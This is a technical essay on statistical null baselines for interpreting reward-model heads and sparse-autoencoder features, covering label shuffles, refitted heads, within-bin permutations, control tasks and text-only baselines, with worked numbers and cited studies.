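Neuroscientists have judged classifier weights in this way for years. *Decoding the perception of pain from fMRI using multivariate pattern analysis* refitted a classifier to 2,000 random relabellings and compared each brain location's weight with the mean and spread of its own null weights. *Sign-Consistency Based Variable Importance for Machine Learning in Brain Imaging* describes an approximation in which the weights are a fixed matrix times the labels, so their null mean and variance can be calculated from the data without refitting. The formula for w₁ has the same property.

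The result changes with further training. While the weights are small, the loss is nearly quadratic. Along a principal axis of M with variance m, the null spread after training time t (the number of steps times the learning rate) is proportional to

(1 − e^(−mt/4)) / √m

Early in training, the null spread grows with √m, as in the first step. Late in training, it is proportional to 1/√m, so a feature with ten times the variance has 3.2 times less null spread. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, 2020) observed a similar rise and fall in the first layers of small networks. They also proved that, for Gaussian inputs, the weights' covariance has the same principal axes as the data's.

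The late-training result assumes many more pairs than dimensions. With 2,000 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, a head can normally fit every randomly assigned preference, and without regularization its weights then keep growing as training continues. The shuffled-preference head should therefore be trained with the same number of pairs, learning rate, optimizer and stopping point as the real one. Simulation is also safer than the first-step formula if the real head was trained with AdamW, the usual optimizer, because AdamW rescales the gradient for each weight.

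### The backbone adapts to the head

Most reward models are trained without freezing the backbone. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) describes the common practice of adding a randomly initialized reward head to a pretrained backbone, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still trains the whole backbone and the head together. Each training pair then pushes the chosen response's activation along w_r and the rejected response's activation in the opposite direction. Training therefore changes the backbone so that chosen and rejected responses separate along a direction that was arbitrary at the start.

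The popular Skywork reward models show how one-sided this adjustment can be. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a randomly initialized head on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two epochs of 81,973 pairs, or about 1,280 steps of 128 pairs each, with a learning rate of 0.000002. AdamW typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so a weight could move by at most roughly 0.0026. The usual starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. If Skywork's head started this way, its final direction is within about eight degrees of its random starting direction.

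The head's own training could then add at most about 0.13 to its cosine with any fixed direction, even if every step moved it in the same direction. Larger alignments would have to come mainly from changes in the backbone. Two such models trained from the same starting head, one on real preferences and one on coin flips, would end up with heads whose cosine with each other is about 0.97 or higher, so comparing the heads alone would reveal almost nothing about what the models had learned.

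Randomizing only the head is therefore a partial null. A new random vector breaks the link that joint training created between the head and the backbone, so even a model trained on poor labels might pass easily. A shuffled-preference head on the trained backbone can have the opposite problem. If preference training has increased the variance along w_r, the shuffled head will also tend to point along w_r, with a random sign. This is another case of the Narcissus effect.

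*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) recommends fitting the head on frozen features before training the whole network, so that the features change less. An analyst who trained a reward model this way could test the head after the first stage, before the backbone had adapted to it.

For jointly trained models, the complete test is to retrain the whole reward model on coin-flip labels, as in the data randomization test that Adebayo and colleagues used on image classifiers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) ran a similar test to measure robustness to bad labels, but did not examine features. It trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on preferences rated on a seven-level scale, with varying shares of the ratings replaced by random ones. The table shows how often each model scored the better response higher on RewardBench, a standard set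 of preference pairs, where chance is 0.5.

| Random labels | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.941 | 0.728 | 0.897 | 0.804 | 0.843 |
| 50% | 0.894 | 0.636 | 0.878 | 0.619 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.872 | 0.548 | 0.743 | 0.724 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.542 | 0.441 | 0.480 | 0.668 | 0.532 |

Partial shuffling is not a null baseline, since a quarter of the real labels were enough for an average of 0.722. *Beyond Binary Preferences* concludes that the model trained on entirely random labels learned essentially nothing, and its average supports this. But that model still chose correctly on 66.8 per cent of the reasoning pairs. With well over a thousand pairs, independent coin flips would almost never produce that result. On RM-Bench, another benchmark, the model scored only 0.398 on safety.

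A likely explanation is that the better responses in a category share some trait, such as length or authorship. A model that arbitrarily leans towards or away from that trait will then be right, or wrong, on many pairs at once. Reversing the sign of the random-label model's scores would turn 0.668 into 0.332. Individual null models can therefore be far from neutral even if their average is at chance, and an analyst who trains only one may mistake its result for a typical one. Each random-label model takes as long to train as an ordinary reward model, whereas a new head on saved activations takes seconds or minutes.

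### Heads trained on other targets

A head trained on coin-flip labels has nothing general to learn, so a head trained on labels with a real pattern is a tougher comparison. For example, the analyst could relabel each pair so that the longer response counts as chosen, then train a head on the same frozen activations. If a feature aligns as well with this head as with the preference head, the alignment is not evidence that the feature is specific to preference.

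Because length and preference are related, the preference head should partly resemble the length head. Suppose people choose the longer response in 60% of the pairs, and length is the only link between the activations and their choices. After one gradient step from zero, the expected preference head is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the length head. The analyst can subtract that multiple from the preference head and test whether a feature still aligns with the remainder. As before, controlling for length may also remove part of a real effect.

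A head trained on another target can also be negatively aligned with preference. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained a head to prefer human-written image captions to model-written ones. On a benchmark where models wrote both responses, the head agreed with the correct label only 36 per cent of the time. The captions it picked also contained more invented objects than randomly selected ones did. A feature may therefore be related to the other target even if its alignment has the opposite sign, so the analyst should compare absolute values too.

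### Six concepts in Skywork

Nadaf's concept analysis of two public reward models needs nulls of this kind. It compares directions with w_r in the same way, but builds them from contrasting texts instead of using SAE features. For each of six concepts, Nadaf paired texts that show the concept with texts that don't. The concept direction is the average difference between their activations, scaled to length one. Nadaf then added multiples of each direction, from −2 to 2, to the model's activation and measured the causal slope, which is the change in score per unit added.

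| Concept | Skywork: cosine with w_r | Slope | Slope / cosine | ArmoRM: cosine with w_r | Slope | Slope / cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.062 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.099 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.085 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.102 |
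| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.079 |

The Skywork cosines are 16 to 22 standard deviations above zero under the isotropic null. But the cosines for confidence and hedging are both strongly positive, even though the two features are close to opposites. If the two directions were exact opposites apart from a shared component, the shared component would account for the average of the two cosines, 0.253. The part that distinguishes confidence from hedging would account for half their difference, 0.008, which is half a standard deviation even under the isotropic null.

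The confident and hedged texts could share something ordinary, such as being longer or better written than their counterparts. By default, the library takes activations from the final layer. There, the average difference in activations multiplied by w_r is the average difference in score between the two sets of texts, apart from the final rescaling. The positive cosines therefore mean that Skywork scored both the confident and the hedged texts above their respective counterparts.

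Another of Nadaf's tests used different texts and gave the opposite signs for two similar concepts. Skywork scored padded answers below shorter ones in three pairs, and confident answers below hedged ones in two pairs. These samples are tiny, but they suggest the sign may depend more on the example texts than on the concept.

The causal slopes add little to the cosines. By default, the library adds the concept direction to the last token's activation at the final layer, so only the rescaling and the head remain. If rms(h) is the root-mean-square size of the activation and v the concept direction, adding αv changes the score by about

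α (w_r·v) / rms(h)

with the learned gains multiplied into w_r. The slope is thus roughly the cosine times a constant, as the ratios of 2.82 to 2.95 in the table confirm. Nadaf takes the straight dose-response lines as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a linear direction. At this layer, though, a small push along almost any direction would give a straight line, including a random one. Adding the vector at an earlier layer would be a more informative test, because the later layers could amplify or cancel it.

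### Null concepts

Agreement's direction still needs to be compared with null directions, which come from the same procedure but have no connection to the concept. The simplest way to make a null direction is to draw random pairs of responses to the same prompt, regardless of content, and average their differences in the same way. Training may have spread the activations along w_r. If 5 per cent of the variance of these differences lies along w_r, a typical null direction will have a cosine with w_r of about 0.22 in absolute value, and agreement's 0.340 will be only 1.5 standard deviations from zero.

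Relabelling the original contrast pairs controls more closely for their texts. The analyst can toss a coin for each pair to decide which text counts as showing the concept, then rebuild the direction. This tests whether the score differs consistently between the two sides of the pairs. Reversing every label changes only the sign of the cosine, so five pairs give only 16 different absolute values, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 1/16. The analyst needs at least six pairs to get below 5 per cent.

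Coin flips also remove any trait that all the concept texts share, such as better writing, so the real directions could beat this null because of that trait alone. To test whether agreement in particular matters, the analyst can pool the pairs from all six concepts and randomly assign them to six new groups, without swapping the two sides of any pair. This preserves the shared trait but mixes the concepts within each group.

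This test should use the average score difference as its statistic rather than the cosine. Mixing concepts cancels some of their separate parts, which makes the shared component a larger fraction of the direction, so the cosine would rise for reasons unrelated to agreement. If agreement's score difference falls within the range of the mixed groups, the data do not support a special role for agreement.

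### ArmoRM's head came last

An analyst can randomize the head of ArmoRM, the other model in the table, much more cleanly. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) froze the backbone of an existing Bradley-Terry reward model and fitted 19 output directions by linear regression, each predicting ratings for one objective, such as helpfulness or correctness. The fit ran on a CPU with saved activations, so an analyst could repeat it many times with shuffled ratings.

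*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026), a study of language model training, explains that shuffling real scores makes a better control than drawing new ones because it preserves their mean, spread and ties. For ArmoRM, the analyst should also keep each response's ratings together, to preserve the correlations between objectives. This shuffle randomizes everything the regression learned, because the backbone never adapted to these 19 directions. However, the null leaves in place the preference training that adapted the backbone to its previous head.

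Nadaf found much smaller cosines in ArmoRM and concluded that its reward does not align cleanly with any single concept. The small cosines may instead be due to the fitting method. With shuffled ratings, ordinary linear regression gives weights whose covariance is proportional to the inverse of the activations' covariance, so the null spread is 3.2 times smaller for a feature with ten times the variance. Concept directions probably lie where activations vary a lot, so a cosine of 0.08 could be more surprising in ArmoRM than the isotropic null suggests. We therefore can't tell from raw cosines which model depends more on a concept.

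ArmoRM also has no single w_r. For each prompt x, a small network assigns a weight g_k(x) to each objective, and the model subtracts a penalty for verbosity. The direction that determines the score is

w(x) = Σ_k g_k(x) ( w_k − λ_k w_verbose )

where w_k is the direction for objective k and λ_k the size of its penalty. Nadaf compared the concepts with the plain average of the 19 directions and acknowledged that this is an approximation. The slopes come from the actual score, which helps explain why the ratio of slope to cosine varies from 0.046 to 0.102. Here the intervention does add information, mainly because the cosine uses the wrong vector. A null for ArmoRM should use w(x) for each prompt.

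The two models are not independent measures of human preference either. ArmoRM's scores determined the chosen and rejected labels for 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs (73 per cent) in the dataset that Liu and colleagues published. If the same feature aligns with both heads, Skywork may have learned the link from ArmoRM.

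## Shuffle the labels and the activations

Some nulls need no training. The analyst keeps the model, the head and the dictionary fixed, computes the feature activations once, and then shuffles the labels or the activations.

Every rearrangement assumes that certain items are exchangeable, meaning that if the claimed relation did not exist, data with those items swapped would be just as likely as the real data.

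| Shuffle | What moves | What stays | What has to be exchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-pair swap | The chosen and rejected labels of each pair | Prompts, topics, texts, all activations and firing counts | The two responses to one prompt |
| Activation shuffle | A feature's activations, across responses | The feature's firing count and range of values | All responses |
| Shuffle within bins | Labels or activations, among similar items only | The above, and any link that runs through the binned property | Items in the same bin |
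| Feature-identity shuffle | The direction that goes with each activation | The number and size of the active values on each response | All features |

### Swapping chosen and rejected

The earlier coin-flip test of preference was a within-pair swap. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the swap doesn't change the mix of topics or any feature's firing count.

Most features are silent on most pairs, which makes the effective sample much smaller than it looks. Suppose a feature's activation differs between the two responses in only 40 of the 2,000 pairs, and is higher on the chosen response in 30 of them. Swapping labels in the other 1,960 pairs changes nothing, so the test rests on 40 coin tosses. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, in either direction, is

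p = 2 × Σ C(40, m) / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0022, with m running from 30 to 40

That is good evidence for a feature the analyst named in advance. But if all 16,384 features differed in 40 pairs, coin tosses would produce about 36 splits this uneven. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes this as a critical weakness of correlating feature activations with labels. A split of 35 to 5 would be much more convincing, because chance would produce only about 0.02 such splits across the whole dictionary. Rare features have the opposite problem, because a feature that differs in fewer than ten pairs can't reach a p-value of 0.0022 even if every pair favours the chosen response. The average feature in the running example fires on only 16 responses.

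Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, ran a similar test on 26 reward models, using their scores rather than their features. They altered prompts or responses in ten ways, such as adding typos or translating the response, and measured how far the model's probability for the preferred response dropped. For each null draw, they randomly flipped the signs of these drops. On chat prompts, translating the responses lowered ArmoRM's probability by half a standard deviation on average, while none of the five changes to the prompt had a significant effect.

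Their sign-flip test assumes that, without a real effect, a fall and a rise of the same size are equally likely. This is a stronger assumption than that the average change is zero. An alteration that raised the probability by 0.01 on 90 per cent of pairs and lowered it by 0.09 on the rest would average zero, but flipping the signs would give quite different data. Swapping preference labels doesn't need this assumption, because if the choice in each pair is a coin flip, both signs are equally likely however lopsided the activations are.

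Some datasets get their pairs by ranking several responses to one prompt, so the pairs share responses. For these, the solution is to shuffle the ranking rather than toss a coin for each pair. If a feature fires on one of four responses, that response has a 1 in 4 chance of ranking first and winning all three of its pairs. Separate coin tosses would put the chance at 1 in 8, so they understate how often a response wins all its pairs by luck. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) shuffled the order 25,000 times for items that language models had compared in pairs, and counted the item that came first as the winner of each comparison.

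Swapping the human labels within each pair tests whether the feature is linked to those labels, regardless of how the reward model uses the feature. To test whether the feature is linked to the model's score, the analyst can keep the scores fixed and swap the feature's activations between the two responses.

Neither version shows that the model uses the feature. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labelled each SAE feature in small language models with the next word most over-represented where it fired. All 16 null features failed the paper's threshold for over-representation. Yet when it removed 405 features with strongly over-represented words, one at a time, only 45 per cent of the removals specifically harmed prediction of the labelled word, compared with 0.5 per cent for control features with similar activity. The labels were therefore informative, but often wrong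 about the features' causal effects.

### Shuffling activations across responses

An activation shuffle randomly reassigns a feature's 4,000 activations among the responses. It is a suitable baseline for claims about single responses, such as "this feature is more active on high-scoring text", but a poor one for preference pairs. Two responses to the same prompt share a topic, so they aren't exchangeable with responses to other prompts.

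Suppose the feature above fires on only one response in each of its 40 pairs, and also fires equally on both responses in 180 other pairs because it tracks a topic. It is active on 210 chosen and 190 rejected responses, a difference of 20. Under within-pair swaps, this difference has a standard deviation of 6.3, so 20 is 3.2 standard deviations from zero. The activation shuffle scatters all 400 active values across the dataset, which raises the standard deviation to 19. The same difference is then only about one standard deviation from zero, and the analyst would miss the effect.

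Testing a claim about a group of features requires shuffling the activations of every feature in the dictionary in the same random order. This preserves the correlations between features and keeps 64 of them active on each response.

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) used a feature-identity shuffle, which draws one random relabelling π of the features and gives the activation of feature j to feature π(j) on every input. The number and size of the active values stayed the same, but the loss from using the SAE's reconstruction rose substantially in GPT-2, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. For a reward model, the analyst would replace each contribution f_i (w_r·d_i) with f_i (w_r·d_π(i)) and check how much worse the total predicts the score. This tests whether each activation belongs with its own direction, so it cannot test preference contrast, which doesn't involve directions.

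The choice of statistic can also distort the comparison. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) searched for the feature whose average activation differed most between two sets of texts, and compared that maximum difference with the maxima from shuffled labels. It used the raw difference because dividing by each feature's spread made the statistic larger under random labels than under the real ones. An analyst who standardized the differences this way could therefore miss a real one.

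### Shuffling within bins

Beating an unrestricted shuffle doesn't rule out confounds, as the earlier length example showed. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether answers to medical questions were correct. Shuffling the labels reduced the probes' AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, from between 0.71 and 0.77 to an average of 0.488. The paper concludes that the probe detects correctness and not "spurious structure in the hidden states", but this doesn't follow from the result. If correct answers tended to be shorter, for example, the shuffle would also have broken the link between length and correctness.

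Shuffling only within bins of similar length keeps that link. For preference pairs, the analyst can record whether people chose the longer or the shorter response, then shuffle these records among pairs with similar differences in length. Suppose the 40 pairs above all belong to a bin where people chose the longer response 75 per cent of the time, and the feature is more active on the longer response in 32 of them. The null then expects

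32 × 0.75 + 8 × 0.25 = 26

pairs in which the feature favours the chosen response, instead of 20. About one draw in ten reaches 30, so a result with a p-value of 0.0022 becomes unremarkable.

The change can be just as large in practice. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) used 21 models from a few families to test whether several measures of a model's internals track its transfer score. One measure had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the scores. Its p-value was 0.0001 when the scores were shuffled across all models, but 0.405 when they were shuffled only within families. The measure separated the families but did not predict which model in a family would do better. Another measure, with a correlation of 0.90, passed both tests.

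Shuffling within bins controls only for the properties that define the bins. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compared how different networks represent pictures of words, and shuffled the words only among others of equal length. Every real score was higher than every shuffled score, even in comparisons that involved an untrained network, so neither word length nor training explained the match.

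Finer bins control for more but leave fewer items to shuffle within each bin. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) matched word pieces on six properties at once, including frequency, length and vector norm. When a bin was empty, its matched random control used looser matches. The paper also ran only 20 shuffles per category, so its p-values could not fall below 1/21, or about 0.048.

Regression is an alternative to binning. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) predicts which response wins from the sign of a feature and the difference in word count, then reports how much the feature's sign changes the predicted chance of winning. The regression uses all the pairs together but assumes that length has a linear effect on the log-odds of winning.

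### Tokens and sentences are not independent

Human labels belong to whole responses, so shuffling them between tokens gives false positives even when the data are almost perfectly balanced.

Suppose the 40-pair feature fires on 50 tokens of each response where it is active, and that people's choices are coin flips. If the pairs split 21 to 19, the closest uneven split, the tokens split 1,050 to 950, and a test that treats the tokens as independent gives a p-value of 0.025. Every split except 20 to 20 would therefore look significant at the 5 per cent level, and coin flips produce an uneven split 87 per cent of the time. Shuffling sentences has the same fault to a lesser degree.

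The error is easy to miss because the estimated effect doesn't change, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out. Only the standard error shrinks, roughly by the square root of the number of copies. One of that paper's test sets contained 5,200 generated responses to eight distinct prompts, and treating the responses as independent could make the standard error about 25 times too small. In *TokEval* (2026), a study of tokenizers, one result had a p-value of 0.00026 when each language counted as a separate observation. Accounting for the same tokenizers appearing in every language raised it to 0.063.

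Model components can also share inputs, so *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) shuffled the labels of attention heads only within each layer. It suggests treating a moderate effect size as a warning sign if its p-value is no longer significant once the test accounts for the grouping.

Some claims are about tokens, for example that a feature fires on the apology within a refusal. Shuffling activations token by token would break up the runs in which features usually fire. A circular shift keeps the runs intact by moving all of a feature's activations along the response by the same random distance and wrapping the end round to the start. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) uses circular shifts, and shuffles of blocks within a story, to control for slow trends in brain recordings.

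### Control tasks and selectivity

Analysts also fit predictors to features, and a flexible predictor can succeed by memorising. Giving each example a random label doesn't measure this ability, because any classifier should then score about chance on new examples, however much it can memorise. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way classifier and got an average accuracy of 0.332, almost exactly chance. It took this as evidence that the classifier wasn't simply separating arbitrary classes, but this accuracy would be expected either way.

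*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compared probes on a real task and an arbitrary but learnable control task. The real task was to predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in the vocabulary and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They called the difference between the accuracies on the two tasks selectivity.

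A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. Its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

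Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a lookup table is the best possible solution. They also asked why anyone should penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. If the aim is to measure how much information the activations R contain about a property T, the most accurate probe is always best, because it gives the tightest lower bound:

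I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average error in predicting it, measured as cross-entropy. They compared the activations with a version stripped of context, such as a fixed vector for each word, instead of using a control task.

They also accept that, by their argument, a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the model, because it could recover the whole sentence from the activations. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract information. For reward models this is the relevant question, because the reward head is linear and can use only what a weighted sum can extract. Their objection is therefore weaker here, but it shows that low selectivity is not evidence that information is missing.

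Another problem is that control accuracy doesn't depend on the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) repeated the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They tested the usual probes and a method that trains a prefix to make the model itself output the tag.

| Probe | Real task, trained GPT-2 | Control, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Control, random GPT-2 |
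|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 35.8 |
| With hidden layer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.7 |
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 7.7 |

If the control measured only the probe's ability to memorise, both control columns would be the same. The trained prefix has the lowest selectivity, yet it learns almost nothing from the random model. A trained model probably makes word identity easier to read, which helps every probe memorise. Hewitt and Liang's results fit this explanation. Their linear probe was slightly less accurate but more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first, and they suggested that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. Reporting both accuracies is therefore better than reporting selectivity alone.

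Control tasks remain standard despite these problems. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) lists them first among its standards for probing. Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted control tasks to reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026). They took activations from a model's written reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe then predicted which activations would produce the correct answer. Its average AUROC across 25 tasks was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

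Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To control for this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. Probes trained on the shuffled labels averaged only 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen. All 50 real probes scored higher, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so position explains little of the result.

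They also kept all activations from one question in the same fold, so that no probe was tested on a question it had trained on. However, the control shuffles labels between questions, so a probe that only detected easy questions would beat it without distinguishing which activations of a given question work. Shuffling labels within each question would test whether the probe can make that distinction, much as a within-pair swap holds the prompt fixed.

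A control task could also help to judge predictors that estimate preferences from a selection of SAE features. *SparseRM* (2025) is one example. It combines selected features with a single reward head, and gives the features' descriptions, such as "WRONG, untrue remarks", as the reason it predicts preferences well. To check whether the same method could learn an arbitrary preference equally well, the analyst would:

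1. Draw a random number for every word in the vocabulary.
2. Score each response by the average of its words' numbers, and mark the higher-scoring response in each pair as chosen.
3. Select features and fit the predictor on 1,000 pairs with these labels, exactly as for the real ones.
4. Compare the accuracy on the other 1,000 pairs with the accuracy for real preferences.
5. Repeat with new random numbers, because one set may happen to agree with what people like.

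Suppose ten features predict 70 per cent of the real choices and 55 per cent of the arbitrary ones, while 2,000 features predict 74 and 71 per cent. The larger set is more accurate, but it can learn almost any preference based on words, so its accuracy is weak evidence that its features describe what people value. The accuracy of the ten features is stronger evidence, provided that the activations encode the words well enough for the control task to be learnable. The analyst can check this by confirming that a predictor using all the features beats chance on the control task.

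## Compare with predictors that see only the text

Shuffling within bins can expose a feature that tracks only length, but binning can control for only a few cues at once. A surface baseline, which predicts the score from the text without using the model's internals, can account for many more cues.

The simplest surface baseline is length alone. Suppose that, across the 2,000 pairs in the running example, the difference in a feature's activation has a correlation of 0.30 with the difference in score. Shuffled data would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.022, so this one is more than 13 standard deviations from zero. Suppose also that the difference in length has a correlation of 0.40 with the score difference and 0.70 with the feature difference. With length held constant, the correlation between feature and score is

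(0.30 − 0.70 × 0.40) / √( (1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.40²) ) ≈ 0.03

or about 1.4 standard deviations from zero.

### Building a surface baseline

The easiest cues to compute are counts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts the characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers in each response. The analyst can easily count lists, headings and stock refusal phrases too. For preference pairs, the analyst regresses the difference in score between the two responses on the differences in their counts.

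The next baseline uses word counts, usually weighted by TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that appear in most texts. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether language models recognise authorship, has a set of baselines worth copying. It fits separate classifiers to short character sequences, to words and word pairs, and to 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation. A fourth classifier uses the average of the token vectors that enter the network's first layer. The study evaluates all four with the same cross-validation as the probes on the model's activations, holding out whole groups of related texts together.

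The baseline also needs enough training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text reached an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. When the target is a reward model's score, the analyst can label as many new responses as needed by running the model on them.

Text-only baselines are often much harder to beat than shuffled labels. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes on a language model's activations to tell ten emotions apart. The best probe was right 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 10.6 per cent with shuffled labels and 54.6 per cent for TF-IDF. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that, for sycophantic responses, the AUROC of TF-IDF was only 0.01 to 0.08 lower than that of activation probes.

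A model's internals sometimes predict much better than the text alone. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.97 for sentiment from activations and 0.83 from TF-IDF, which cannot identify "not bad" as praise. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-based classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than a probe when both were tested on other datasets. None of these four comparisons involved a reward model.

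### Measuring what the feature adds

One method is to residualize the score. The analyst predicts each pair's score difference from the surface cues, subtracts the prediction, and tests the feature against the remainder. The analyst also needs to residualize the feature, because adjusting only the score shrinks the estimated effect in the opening example to 1 − 0.70², or about half, of its true size.

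The regression should use differences within pairs, because a correction that works across a whole dataset can fail within prompts. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits a smooth curve of reward against length over all responses and subtracts it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested this correction on five reward models in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). On one set of general instructions, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four newest models ended up with negative correlations, and three of those correlations were stronger than before the correction.

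Residualizing, like the earlier controls for length, can remove part of a real effect, and it leaves other surface cues in place. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty on length, its average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. Its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. A feature whose effect remains after controlling for length could similarly be tracking a confident tone.

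In matching, the analyst keeps only pairs whose responses are close in length and layout, and so doesn't have to assume a shape for the relation between length and score. This shrinks the sample. If one pair in ten qualifies, 200 of the 2,000 pairs remain, and the standard deviation of a chance correlation rises from 0.022 to 0.071.

Analysts can also create matched pairs by asking a language model to change one attribute of a response, but the model may change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel. A review full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that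 the opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that it has no effect.

This correction assumes that the rewriter has the same side effects in both directions. That is plausible for typos but less so for length, since lengthening a response adds material and shortening it removes some.

The third method compares held-out predictions with and without the feature. In the opening example, length alone explains 16 per cent of the variance in score differences and the feature alone explains 9 per cent. Adding the feature to length raises the variance explained by less than 0.1 percentage points.

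It matters that the text baseline and the representation are fitted together, because subtracting their separate scores can mislead. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses separate scores, subtracting the accuracy of the strongest text baseline from the probe's best accuracy. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) explain the problem in *Conditional probing*. A representation might encode a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it ambiguous. It would then score below a baseline that uses the word's identity, even though it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks. They therefore train one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline plus the representation, and take the difference. On ELMo, the early language model from the control-task experiments, the second layer scored 0.04 bits below the first for parts of speech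 when each was probed alone. Conditioning on word identity halved the gap.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, apply the same idea to preference data. They train SAEs on text embeddings of the two responses, then predict the human choice from each feature together with the difference in word count. If the word count is left out, features that resemble length appear among the preferences. The embeddings come from a separate general-purpose model, so the SAE features describe the data and not a reward model. Predictions using about four active features per pair achieved 67 per cent of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. An analyst could use embeddings like these as a stronger text-only baseline than TF-IDF.

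### A silhouette of 0.79

In August 2026, *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* tested a promising set of SAE features against text baselines. The rewards, on a scale from −1 to 3, came from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems rather than from a reward model trained on preferences. The study took 1,000 completions with rewards of at least 2.0 and 1,000 with rewards of at most 0.5, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts.

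To measure how well the features separated the two groups, the study used the silhouette. If a is a completion's average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the other group, its silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score, averaged over all completions, is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for groups that overlap. With all 16,384 features it was 0.005. The study then kept only the features that individually separated the groups and plotted the completions with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a map. The score rose to 0.79. Much of that rise results from the selection itself, because the study chose features that separated these completions and then computed the score on the same completions.

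Classifiers that saw only the text also separated the groups:

| Text features | Cross-validated AUROC |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF, full text | 0.84 ± 0.03 |
| TF-IDF, digits removed | 0.85 ± 0.02 |
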